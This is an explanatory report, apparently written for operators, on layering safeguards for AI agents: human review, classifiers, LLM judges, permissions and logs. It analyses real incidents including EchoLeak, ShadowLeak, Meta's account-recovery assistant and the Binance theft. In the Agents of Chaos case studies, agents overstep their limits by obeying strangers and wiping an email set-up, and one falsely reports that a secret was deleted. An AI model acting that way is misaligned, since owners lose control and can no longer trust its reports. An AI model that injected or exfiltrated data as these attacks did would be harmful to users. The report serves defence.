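However, experiments may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence or none. This is another reason to expect professional reviewers to do better than Anthropic's testers.

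### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. A manager who only approves refunds may eventually forget how to assess a complaint herself. They propose several remedies:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- The agent presents related actions together, so that the reviewer can judge them as a unit.
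- The organisation plants known errors among the cases and gives a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training.
- Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- The person who approves an action does not benefit from it.
- Someone re-examines past decisions.

The paper draws these ideas from research on automation and human factors but does not test them together. Planted errors are particularly useful because they let the shop measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one from a study of programmers. They may be less useful for keeping people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

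Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, and reviewers might then try to raise their scores instead of making good decisions.

### Whether people should stay in the loop

The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that when an agent takes many actions, approving each one is no longer a meaningful control. It points out that experienced Claude Code users have already moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in. They turn on full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

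According to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said at a conference in March 2026 that security teams rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. She also said that a human in the loop is not a long-term solution for operations at scale. A weak approval step can do harm if it gives the operator a reason to relax other controls.

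Others at the conference disagreed. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx found it hard to consider removing people completely, and David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not yet let an agent lead the company's defence. They were discussing defence against cyberattacks, where a slow response causes harm that a delayed refund does not.

Human review is most justified when a decision is irreversible, expensive or open to dispute. For example, a customer may ask for a refund after the deadline because she was in hospital. The shop's policy does not settle her case, and if she challenges a refusal, someone with the authority to change it should answer her. A classifier could not take responsibility for the decision, even if it could estimate what managers usually decide.

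Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes production changes themselves is consistent with its study. The testers missed one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, whereas someone reviewing a single planned change to a live system knows it matters and can take the time to check it. The evidence supports having people review a small number of important decisions and using software to enforce firm limits on the rest.

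Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk suggests that a company log the AI's decisions, have a reviewer record whether she would have made the same ones, and remove her from the process as agreement approaches 100%. But a reviewer who approves everything would also produce nearly perfect agreement. The test would be more reliable if the reviewer decided each case before seeing the AI's answer, and if the company counted disagreements on rare, high-stakes cases separately.

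### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, which an ordinary refund agent probably is not. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

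- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 takes effect on the same postponed dates as the logging duties.

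The article does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias and divides responsibility for reducing it unevenly between providers and deployers. Yet the deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and targets. Awareness may also have little effect, since Li and colleagues found that people who knew about the risks often failed to protect themselves. A provider could satisfy the wording by displaying a warning on the screen. A deployer that wants effective oversight would have to measure what its reviewers catch.

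### The five cases under review

**(a) Harmful content.** The agent answers chats immediately, so nobody approves each answer. A person can help when the moderation result is uncertain, such as when a customer asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Reviewers who sample past chats may find an answer the agent should not have given, but the shop cannot take it back.

**(b) Hidden instructions.** A reviewer has a good chance of stopping the email if the screen shows the outside address and the customer details in the message. Her chance is much lower if the screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "reply to complaint", because the hidden text may have influenced the summary too. It is also lower if she has already approved 50 ordinary emails that day.

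**(c) A stolen credential.** A thief using an employee's stolen credential requests ordinary refunds, so a manager who reads the requests has no reason to refuse them. Calling the employee would expose the theft, but the shop cannot call about every refund. If the thief has stolen a manager's credential, the shop also needs a rule that nobody can approve their own requests.

**(d) The wrong batch.** Review works best here if the manager approves the plan as a whole. She needs to see the dates the agent chose, the number of orders and their total value next to the courier's record of the delay. She could then find the mistake in a few minutes. Approving 400 refunds one at a time would take her more than 13 hours at two minutes each, and every refund would look normal.

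**(e) The insider.** Approving each look-up would bring the support desk to a halt. A supervisor could instead review the weekly counts from the log, and may know that the employee was covering for a colleague or handling a product recall. If there is no such explanation, the supervisor can suspend the employee's access, but the shop cannot recover the records the employee has already copied.

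## What the layers cover together

Each case needs more than one layer. A supervisor can question the insider only because the log shows how many look-ups she made, and that information is useful only if someone can suspend her account. In the table below, "prevent" means a layer can stop the harm before it happens, "limit" means it can cap the damage, and "detect" means it can reveal the harm afterwards.

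| Layer | (a) Harmful content | (b) Hidden instructions | (c) Stolen credential | (d) Wrong batch | (e) Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | Prevent | Prevent, if it also scans tickets | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Model-level safety | Prevent | Prevent | No effect | Prevent, if the model asks before paying | No effect |
| Authorization | No effect | Prevent, if the task is narrow | Limit | Limit | Limit |
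| Action check | No effect | Prevent | No effect | Prevent, if it receives the courier's records | No effect |
| Audit log | Detect | Detect | Detect, from the sign-in record | Detect | Detect |
| Human review | Detect, in samples | Prevent, if the screen shows the address | No effect, unless someone calls the employee | Prevent, if a manager sees the whole plan | Detect, from weekly counts |

"Prevent" does not mean "always prevent", since a model that ignores the hidden instructions in one ticket may follow them in another.

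Input moderation, model-level safety and the action check do not stop the stolen credential or the insider, because those requests look normal. All three layers have a miss rate of 100% for these failures. If the shop bought two more input classifiers, every stolen credential would still get past all three classifiers. A check on the device used to sign in would do more, even if it caught only half of the thieves.

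### Multiplying miss rates

People often justify layering by multiplying. Suppose three checks miss 10%, 20% and 17% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely, all three miss

10% × 20% × 17% = 0.34%

or about 3 attacks in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks share some feature that none of the checks can recognise, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. The checks must then do better on the remaining 95% of attacks. The check that misses 10% overall, for instance, misses (10% − 5%) / 95%, or about 5.3%, of the rest. The other two miss about 15.8% and 12.6%. The joint miss rate becomes

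5% + 95% × 5.3% × 15.8% × 12.6% ≈ 5.1%

This is 15 times the first answer, even though testing each check alone would give the same results in both situations. Improving the checks on ordinary attacks would barely help, because the joint rate will stay at or above 5% until one of them can recognise the shared feature.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme version of this argument for AI safety methods. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, all ten would fail in 10% of cases, the same rate as a single method.

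For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the exact relationship is

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stress that this holds only when both checks examine the same inputs. Developers usually test each safeguard against attacks designed for that safeguard, and those results cannot simply be multiplied.

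### Rules and judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much checks on agent actions overlap. Yang tested a set of 174 pattern rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two model judges, each missing 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
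| Pattern rules missing 13.4%, and one of these judges | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed 29 actions in common, nearly five times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with the others about as much as judges from a single vendor overlapped with each other.

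Yang also counted the actions that three judges missed but an extra layer caught, and added up the counts for the four possible sets of three judges. The pattern rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding rules for cloud services cut the pattern rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but their total stayed at 86 because the judges had already caught every additional action these rules caught. A layer's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will add.

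The rules' advantage has limits. They missed 52.9% of one group of 87 dangerous actions, mostly in areas they did not cover, so as a second layer they would let through about half of what a judge missed. On another team's collection of risky commands, the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between none and complete. Yang reports no correlation between rules and judges in the main test but does not claim to have proved them independent. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker would look for actions that get past both.

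One judge's miss rate depends on whether staff are available to review the actions it refers to them. For 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, it answered "review", asking for a person to decide. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. The higher figure applies when nobody is available to review the referrals, unless the system blocks such actions automatically.

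### False alarms add up

If any layer can block a request, each new layer gives an honest customer another chance of being turned away. With independent false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 0.4%, the share of good requests blocked is

1 − 99% × 98% × 99.6% ≈ 3.4%

Here overlap is useful. If the three checks made their mistakes on the same requests, they would block only 2%.

Layers can also combine to cause false alarms that no single layer causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and tested them on 100 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones. When they ran each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts drew a refusal from at least one. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards changed the text the model received, which altered both the model's answers and what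 the other safeguards examined. Refusal rates this high are unlikely in a current product, but an operator can find such interactions only by testing the whole system.

### What a person adds to a classifier

The test in which Anthropic's vendor inserted a dangerous command into each coding session also shows how much two very different layers overlap. Anthropic reports how often the tester and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

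| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either a refusal by the person or a block by the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

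This is mostly because the testers caught so little. Even if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the combined rate would have been only 90.5%. But the mistakes also overlapped to some extent. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The commands that got past the classifier were probably less obviously dangerous, and so harder for people to catch as well.

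For someone who relies on approving each command, the classifier would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%. A layer's contribution depends on which layers are already there. The result covers only prompts for single commands. A manager who compares a batch of refunds with the courier's records could catch mistakes that a classifier without those records cannot detect.

### Removing a layer to see what it does

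Developers commonly measure a layer's contribution by switching it off and counting what changes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found that 16 of 19 layered defences against prompt injection had been evaluated by removing or isolating their parts. The result can depend heavily on how the layer is switched off.

BARBICAN is a gateway that screens what agents send to tools, and the group that built it also ran the study. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. If nothing releases a borderline input, the gateway blocks it. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 went to the classifier.

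| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with borderline inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Off, with borderline inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, with borderline inputs treated as attacks | 12 |
| On, but always answering "attack" | 12 |
| On, but always answering "harmless" | 140 |

A conventional test would have reported the first figure, which is misleading because treating the inputs as allowed also switches off the rule that blocks unresolved cases. Holding the classifier's answer constant leaves every other part of the gateway in place. The two constant answers led to different outcomes for only 152 inputs, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than 152 decisions.

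All 152 were attacks, and the gateway's release rules would not have let any legitimate borderline request through, so a perfect classifier could have done no better than one that always answered "attack". Fixing a fault in how the classifier processed text made it much better at telling attacks from harmless inputs, but the gateway as a whole then missed 41 more attacks. A stronger classifier in the same position changed 16 decisions. When the researchers moved that classifier to an earlier stage, where it helped decide which inputs were borderline, it changed 1,015 decisions, 577 of them for the better.

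BARBICAN is a single system, and most of its test prompts came from the group's own generator. In a second system that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated with public classifiers, about half of the borderline inputs were attacks and the final classifier was clearly useful. An operator can tell which situation applies from two extra test runs, one for each fixed answer.

Removing one layer at a time can also hide how useful a layer is as a backup. Zhou and colleagues tested SafeShield on 400 harmful prompts with different stages switched off.

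| Stages running | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 297 ms |
| All except the input check | 6.75% | 4,008 ms |
| All except the output check | 0.25% | 286 ms |
| All except both checks | 16.5% | 2,436 ms |

The output check matters most when the input check fails. With the input check off, it cut successful attacks from 66 to 27, but removing it alone would have seemed to make no difference. An operator who removed it to save money might therefore not notice the loss until the input check failed.

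The layers also depend on what they pass to each other. SafeShield's final check decides whether to release an answer, partly by comparing it with the documents the system retrieved. When Zhou and colleagues withheld those documents from the final check, its accuracy on 200 examples fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%, while the answers it released were about as well supported as before, so the main harm was that it blocked good answers.

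More information can also make a check worse, as it did when Anthropic gave its action classifier the agent's tool results. The shop could give its action check specific facts from trusted systems, such as the courier's delivery dates, and withhold the ticket text.

### Order

Running quick checks first saves work when they reject a request, which is why SafeShield was so much slower at handling harmful prompts without its input check. But a legitimate request has to pass every layer, so honest customers experience most of the delay. In two log entries from the SafeShield paper, the system rejected an attack in 0 ms and took 917 ms to answer a harmless question.

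An early approval should not let a request skip a later check for something different. Claude Code's auto mode therefore suspends a user's broadest permission rules, which would otherwise run before the action classifier. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands; 5% had rules that allow any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad in practice. If auto mode followed such rules, most dangerous commands from those users' agents would never reach the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

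For the shop's agent, a sensible order would start with sign-in and a limit on which records the agent can fetch. Input checks would run before the model. The permission check would run before the action check, so that the shop doesn't pay for a language model to assess a refund that a fixed rule forbids. A person would review only actions that had passed both the permission and action checks, and the gateway would repeat the permission check just before payment.

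### Failing closed

A check that fails open misses every attack while it is out of service. Suppose an action check misses 17% of attacks when it is running and is unavailable 1% of the time. If it fails open, its average miss rate rises only to about 17.8%. That average holds only if the timing of attacks is unrelated to outages, and an attacker who can overload the check can cause an outage and attack during it.

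If the check fails closed, the shop loses service instead. With three required checks that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one will be down for about 26 hours a year. Refunds can usually wait that long, but answers about opening hours don't need to, so the shop should decide for each action what happens when a check is unavailable.

A system that blocks every request it can't determine to be safe or harmful also blocks some harmless requests. The gateway blocked 18.0% of the harmless prompts in a separate set that BARBICAN's developers had not generated. When the researchers installed the stronger classifier, it correctly labelled 114 harmless borderline inputs, but the gateway still blocked all of them.

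### Shared dependencies

Layers that look separate may rely on the same component:

| Shared component | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Policy store | Someone enters a refund limit of $10,000 instead of $100. The permission check, the action check and the approval rule all apply the wrong limit. |
| Identity provider | An intruder who can issue sign-in tokens can act as both the employee who requests a refund and the manager who approves it. |
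| Language model | The agent misreads a ticket. The same model checks the action and writes the summary for the reviewer, and may misread the ticket again. |
| Logging pipeline | Every layer keeps working, but nobody receives an alert or can reconstruct what happened. |

A component that every check relies on sets a minimum for the joint miss rate. If errors in the policy store disable every check for 1% of attacks, at least 1% of attacks will get through, however many checks the shop adds. Some sharing is worth the risk, since three separate copies of the refund limit would soon differ. The shop could keep one policy store, require two people to make any change to it, and have the payment system enforce a daily cap that is stored separately.

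Operators can easily overlook their dependence on model providers. While collecting results from one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older model, Opus 4.8, handled 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. If an operator uses one provider for both its agent and its action check, both could change on the same day, and the operator would need that field in its log to notice.

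*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a way to contain such failures. Each operation has a written contract that sets out its permitted inputs and results. A separate verifier checks each contract, so an attacker who takes over one verifier can affect only one operation. But the design still has a shared dependency in its logs. Several of its arguments assume that no agent can tamper with the logs, and ElBendary acknowledges that some of the protection fails if one can.

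### Structure and meaning

ElBendary distinguishes structural checks from semantic ones. Structural checks test properties that ordinary software can verify, such as whether a call has the right format, belongs to the right task and appears in the log. Semantic checks concern meaning, such as whether content is harmful or suits its context. ElBendary argues that structural controls can confine the risk from misleading content to the parts of the system that interpret language, but cannot guarantee that those parts interpret it correctly. If the risk there is too high, more structural controls will not improve the interpretation.

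The paper's example is a system that screens job applications. The system's contract can forbid the use of protected characteristics, and software can check which fields the agent used, but it cannot detect whether an allowed field is a substitute for a forbidden one.

At the shop, a refund for a kettle that was never broken can likewise pass every structural check. ElBendary also notes that misleading text can influence the structured data an agent produces, so a correctly formatted claim form may contain a false account of the damage.

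The paper argues for these propositions informally and does not test a working system, but this one is hard to dispute. It limits what structural controls can establish about a request, though they can still reduce the harm. An $89 cap cannot show whether the kettle was broken, but it limits the shop's loss from a lie about the kettle to $89. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend such fixed controls wherever operators can define a security property outside the model.

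### When less authority is better than more layers

Every layer costs money, delays requests and needs maintenance, and it may add little protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results partly support this criticism. Each of the four pairs of safeguards they tested let through at least as many attacks as the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone. A combination of six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, but it refused 82% of the harmless prompts. The safeguards were weak and the model was old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

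False confidence may be the most expensive problem. Suppose attackers try 1,000 times a year to get a refund through the agent, and each success costs the shop the agent's full refund limit.

| Design | Refund limit | Successful attacks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | $89 | 100 | $8,900 |
| Three checks, if they were independent | $1,000 | 3.4 | $3,400 |
| Three checks with a 5% shared blind spot | $1,000 | 51 | $51,000 |

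Raising the limit to $1,000 would increase a shop's losses almost sixfold, even with three checks. A shop that multiplied the miss rates might think the checks made the higher limit safe, because it would expect its losses to fall by more than half.

Even with the limit at $89, the extra checks may not be worth having. Three checks with the shared blind spot would reduce the yearly loss from $8,900 to about $4,500. If the shop handles 100,000 good requests a year, it would wrongly block 3.4% of them instead of 1%, or about 2,400 more. The shop would save less than $2 for each additional good request it blocked, before paying for the checks. The same checks could easily be worthwhile for an irreversible harm, such as the theft of the customer database.

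It is often better to give an agent less authority if it can still be useful. An agent that can reply only through the ticket it is working on cannot email customer details to an outside address, even if it tries to follow a hidden instruction to do so. The agent could also draft refunds for an employee to send, which might suit a shop that issues ten refunds a day. If the returns policy can be written as a fixed rule, such as a full refund once the warehouse has scanned the returned item, ordinary software can pay the refund, and the language model only has to explain the decision to the customer.

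Adding layers makes sense when the agent needs its authority and a mistake would be serious. Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways, then measuring the whole system. For the shop, a daily refund cap or a device check would probably add more than another classifier. A team too small to answer alerts or review escalated cases should not rely on those layers, and should give the agent only as much authority as its automatic limits can safely contain.

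## What recorded incidents show about each layer

The shop in the coverage table is imaginary, but real companies have had several of the same kinds of incidents. The incident most similar to the shop agent example happened at Meta in the spring of 2026.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. From about 17 April until early June, attackers got it to email them password resets for other people's Instagram accounts. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attackers could have read a victim's direct messages, contact details and date of birth, but Meta did not know what they had read.

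In its breach notice, Meta said the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address the requester gave matched the one on file. The assistant was therefore a confused deputy, starting resets for people with no right to the account. A fixed rule comparing the two addresses would have stopped these resets.

Input moderation had little to detect, because account owners who have lost access to their old email make the same request. An action check that compared the reset with the user's request would have found a match, as it would for the thief at the shop. A more cautious model might have refused more often, but it could not have told an owner from a thief by reading the message.

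According to Meta, the flaw affected only accounts without two-factor authentication, so a second sign-in check limited the damage. Monitoring seems to have limited it much less. The attacks lasted more than six weeks, averaging over 400 accounts a day, and security researchers were posting about them before Meta announced a fix. If Meta logged where it sent each reset, a daily search for addresses that did not match the account would have exposed the problem almost immediately.

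Android Authority's *Hackers stole high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta AI nicely* reports that locked-out users complained they could not reach a human representative. Staff handling such complaints might have noticed the pattern of thefts sooner. Meta eventually disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts, taking away its authority rather than adding another filter.

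### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) follows the company's first incident report, which describes an attack that took months:

| Date | Event |
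|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installs tampered software. Binance detects it, replaces his computer and resets his credentials, but the attackers have already learned his role and his colleagues' names. |
| September | A second engineer runs malicious code on a company computer as part of a fake job interview. The computer's security software does not detect it. |
| 20 October | Using that computer and an internal AI tool, the attackers take control of two more engineers' computers. One belongs to the engineer from June, and it holds a token that lets its holder deploy software. |
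| 29 October | The attackers use stolen credentials to deploy a script, reach the service that signs wallet transactions and start moving funds. |

The token was probably the most serious weakness in access control. Binding it to a secret key might not have helped, because the attackers controlled the computer that would have held the key. They would have had more trouble getting around a limit on what the token could deploy, or a rule requiring a second person to approve any change that could reach the signing service.

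An approval step protects only the route it is on. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), the transfers did not go through the normal withdrawal process, so any review there would not have run. Kodathala's agents similarly bypassed the aiAuthZ gateway by using tools that were not connected to it.

Mynavi News notes that the initial report on the theft omits which of the AI tool's functions the attackers abused, so outsiders cannot tell whether a prompt filter, a better-trained model or narrower permissions would have stopped them at that step. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. On the day of the theft, the attackers used valid credentials and a script, so screening a model's input would have made no difference by then.

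An internal alert about large transfers revealed the theft. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. But the attackers had moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes, and they made their last transfer nearly four hours after the first.

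Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through because the attackers had given themselves rights over a wallet on the blockchain itself, outside the withdrawal system. The company also splits control of its wallet keys among several parties, so no single key could cancel those rights, and it had to work out a new procedure during the attack. Splitting the keys protects against misuse by one person, but here it slowed the emergency response. An operator that requires several people to approve actions should also check how quickly those people can respond in an emergency.

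### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated the best-known leak through prompt injection, using a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee, it would also collect other data it had access to and send it to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything.

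*EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and a restriction on outside connections. The researchers worked on these safeguards one at a time until a single message defeated all three. Multiplying the three miss rates would therefore have given Microsoft a very misleading estimate of its risk.

Stronger sign-in checks would not have helped, since a genuine employee was using Copilot. Human approval could not have helped either, because the data left without any request for permission. A rule that stopped Copilot from contacting outside addresses once it had read a stranger's email might have worked, but it would also have disabled some useful functions.

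The damage was limited mainly because researchers found the flaw first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers. Judgments of the flaw's severity differ, with Microsoft scoring it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database 7.5.

A lack of known victims is weaker evidence when an attack leaves few traces. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The stolen data left from the provider's servers rather than the user's computer, so a customer's own monitoring could have missed it. Such a customer depends on the provider's records, which can also be incomplete, as the gap in Copilot's audit log shows.

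### Compromised tools and divided tasks

An agent can also do exactly what its user wants while using a tool that someone has tampered with. Kodathala lists the case of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service. It had 15 clean releases before one included code that stole emails.

If the shop's agent had used this package, it would have sent the right message to the right customer. Moderation, authorization and the action check would have passed the call, and the agent's log would have contained a normal email. A review before installation would have found nothing wrong with the first 15 releases. The shop could have blocked automatic updates and required a review of each new version. It could also have compared its log with the email provider's record of sent messages.

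Kodathala also mentions tampered versions of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different language models. Users downloaded these versions about 47,000 times in the three hours before they were withdrawn, so a weekly security review would have come too late.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split harmful work into tasks that looked harmless. Kodathala, citing a vendor's blog, reports that coding agents did 80% to 90% of the work, against roughly 30 targets. Checks on single messages are poorly suited to such a campaign, and a developer has a better chance of catching it by examining an account's activity over time. The targets could not rely on the attackers' model or its filters, so they had to depend on their own sign-in checks, permissions and monitoring.

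### The Agents of Chaos study

Company reports describe only what the company has found and chosen to publish. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a laboratory and published full chat logs, so their study is a much better record of what the agents did, though the conditions were less typical.

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own email account, chat account, memory and virtual computer. The researchers gave them unrestricted use of the command line, placed no limits on their tools and let them rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper presents 11 case studies of failures and describes some attempts that did not work, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

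In one case study, people with no authority over the agents asked them to run commands, transfer files and hand over emails, and the agents mostly complied. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine unrelated to him. In another case study, researchers planted a fictional owner's personal details in a mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the owner's social security number but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, in response to a broader request. Here, model-level safety depended on how the request was worded. An access rule allowing only the owner to read the mailbox would have applied to both requests.

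A third case shows how approval can fail. A researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It asked her twice to confirm, and she did both times. The reset cut the agent off from its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

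The confirmation prompt appeared, but the wrong person answered it. The agent's false report supports Silverlock's advice not to base a log on the agent's own account.

### Classifying the eleven failures

Kodathala classifies seven of the 11 case studies as identity or authorization failures, two as resource exhaustion and two as outside authorization. Kodathala designed aiAuthZ, an authorization product, and so has an interest in finding failures that such a product can prevent.

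The classification of the email reset is debatable. Kodathala puts it outside authorization, as a destructive action by an owner who is permitted to take it. But in the original study, someone other than the owner asked for the reset. Reclassifying it would raise the number of identity or authorization failures to eight, so Kodathala's classification does not favour the product in this instance.

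The study's set-up matters more, because its agents had almost no access control and many of the failures were, unsurprisingly, failures of access control. Agents with strict permissions and poorly trained models would probably have failed in a different mix of ways. Many of the cases also have more than one possible remedy. When an agent obeys a stranger, a security engineer may see a missing permission check where a model developer sees a model that ranks instructions badly.

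Kodathala also reconstructed the 11 cases and ran each on six models with dangerous tools available. That gives six trials per case:

| Kodathala's group | Case studies | Trials in which a model made the dangerous call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or authorization | 7 | 6 of 42 |
| Resource exhaustion | 2 | 1 of 12 |
| Outside authorization | 2 | 6 of 12 |

The models repeated relatively few of the authorization failures, and none of the six disclosed the planted personal details. The original agents may not have been unusually weak, since the reconstructions were simpler than two weeks of live conversation. But the results show that a documented failure of one agent is poor evidence of how often others will fail. Shapira and colleagues make no claim about frequency. They set out to establish that such failures exist, which requires only one example.

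### Prevented attacks and partial accounts

Companies rarely publish the attacks they stop. Binance is a partial exception, as it reported detecting and preventing 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. A success rate based on those 57 successes and one failure would not be useful, because Binance did the counting and most of the 57 may have been far less serious than the one that succeeded.

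Incident counts can't be used to compare layers unless the number of attempts is also known. Suppose that companies face 10,000 injection attempts and 40 attempts to use stolen credentials in a year. If their safeguards stop 99.9% of the injections and half of the credential attempts, there will be 10 injection incidents and 20 credential incidents. There are only twice as many credential incidents, but the safeguards' failure rate is 500 times as high for stolen credentials.

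Surveys do not fill this gap. Kodathala cites one in which 88% of organisations reported a confirmed or suspected security incident involving AI agents in the previous year, but the figure does not separate incidents by certainty or severity.

The evidence on prompt injection has a different bias, since much of it comes from researchers. A Sophos specialist, writing in SC Media before the Binance theft, observed that the most prominent examples were demonstrations. The article also cites a Google study that found real injected instructions on public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempted data theft. The study counted 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but an attempt on a web page may never reach an agent that would follow it.

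Early accounts of an incident are often wrong or incomplete. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported a suspected compromise of one engineer's laptop. Four days later the company described several compromised computers and an AI tool. In the Instagram case, Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relayed researchers' reports that hackers had also got into accounts with two-factor authentication, which Meta's later account contradicts. If the researchers were right, two-factor authentication, which seems to have limited the damage, gave less protection than Meta's account suggests.

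Some reports give too little detail to assign a failure to any layer. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a report by The Information that one of Meta's in-house agents had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorized people. This may be the closest case here to the shop's wrong batch, in which an agent causes harm without an attacker. But the account is brief and omits the agent's task, its permissions and whether anyone approved its actions.

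A company that writes its own incident report also has a reason to make the attack look hard to stop. Binance wrote that its security software had missed "0-day malware", which suggests that detection was nearly impossible. According to Help Net Security, the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that no such thing exists, and that employees had run malicious software that the company's tools did not recognise. His account puts more of the blame on letting employees run unknown code.

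After the theft, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra called for tighter limits on employees' permissions and on what they can download and run. Either limit might have stopped the attack. But Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, described a long campaign against hundreds of employees and systems, so attackers who failed at one point could have tried another.

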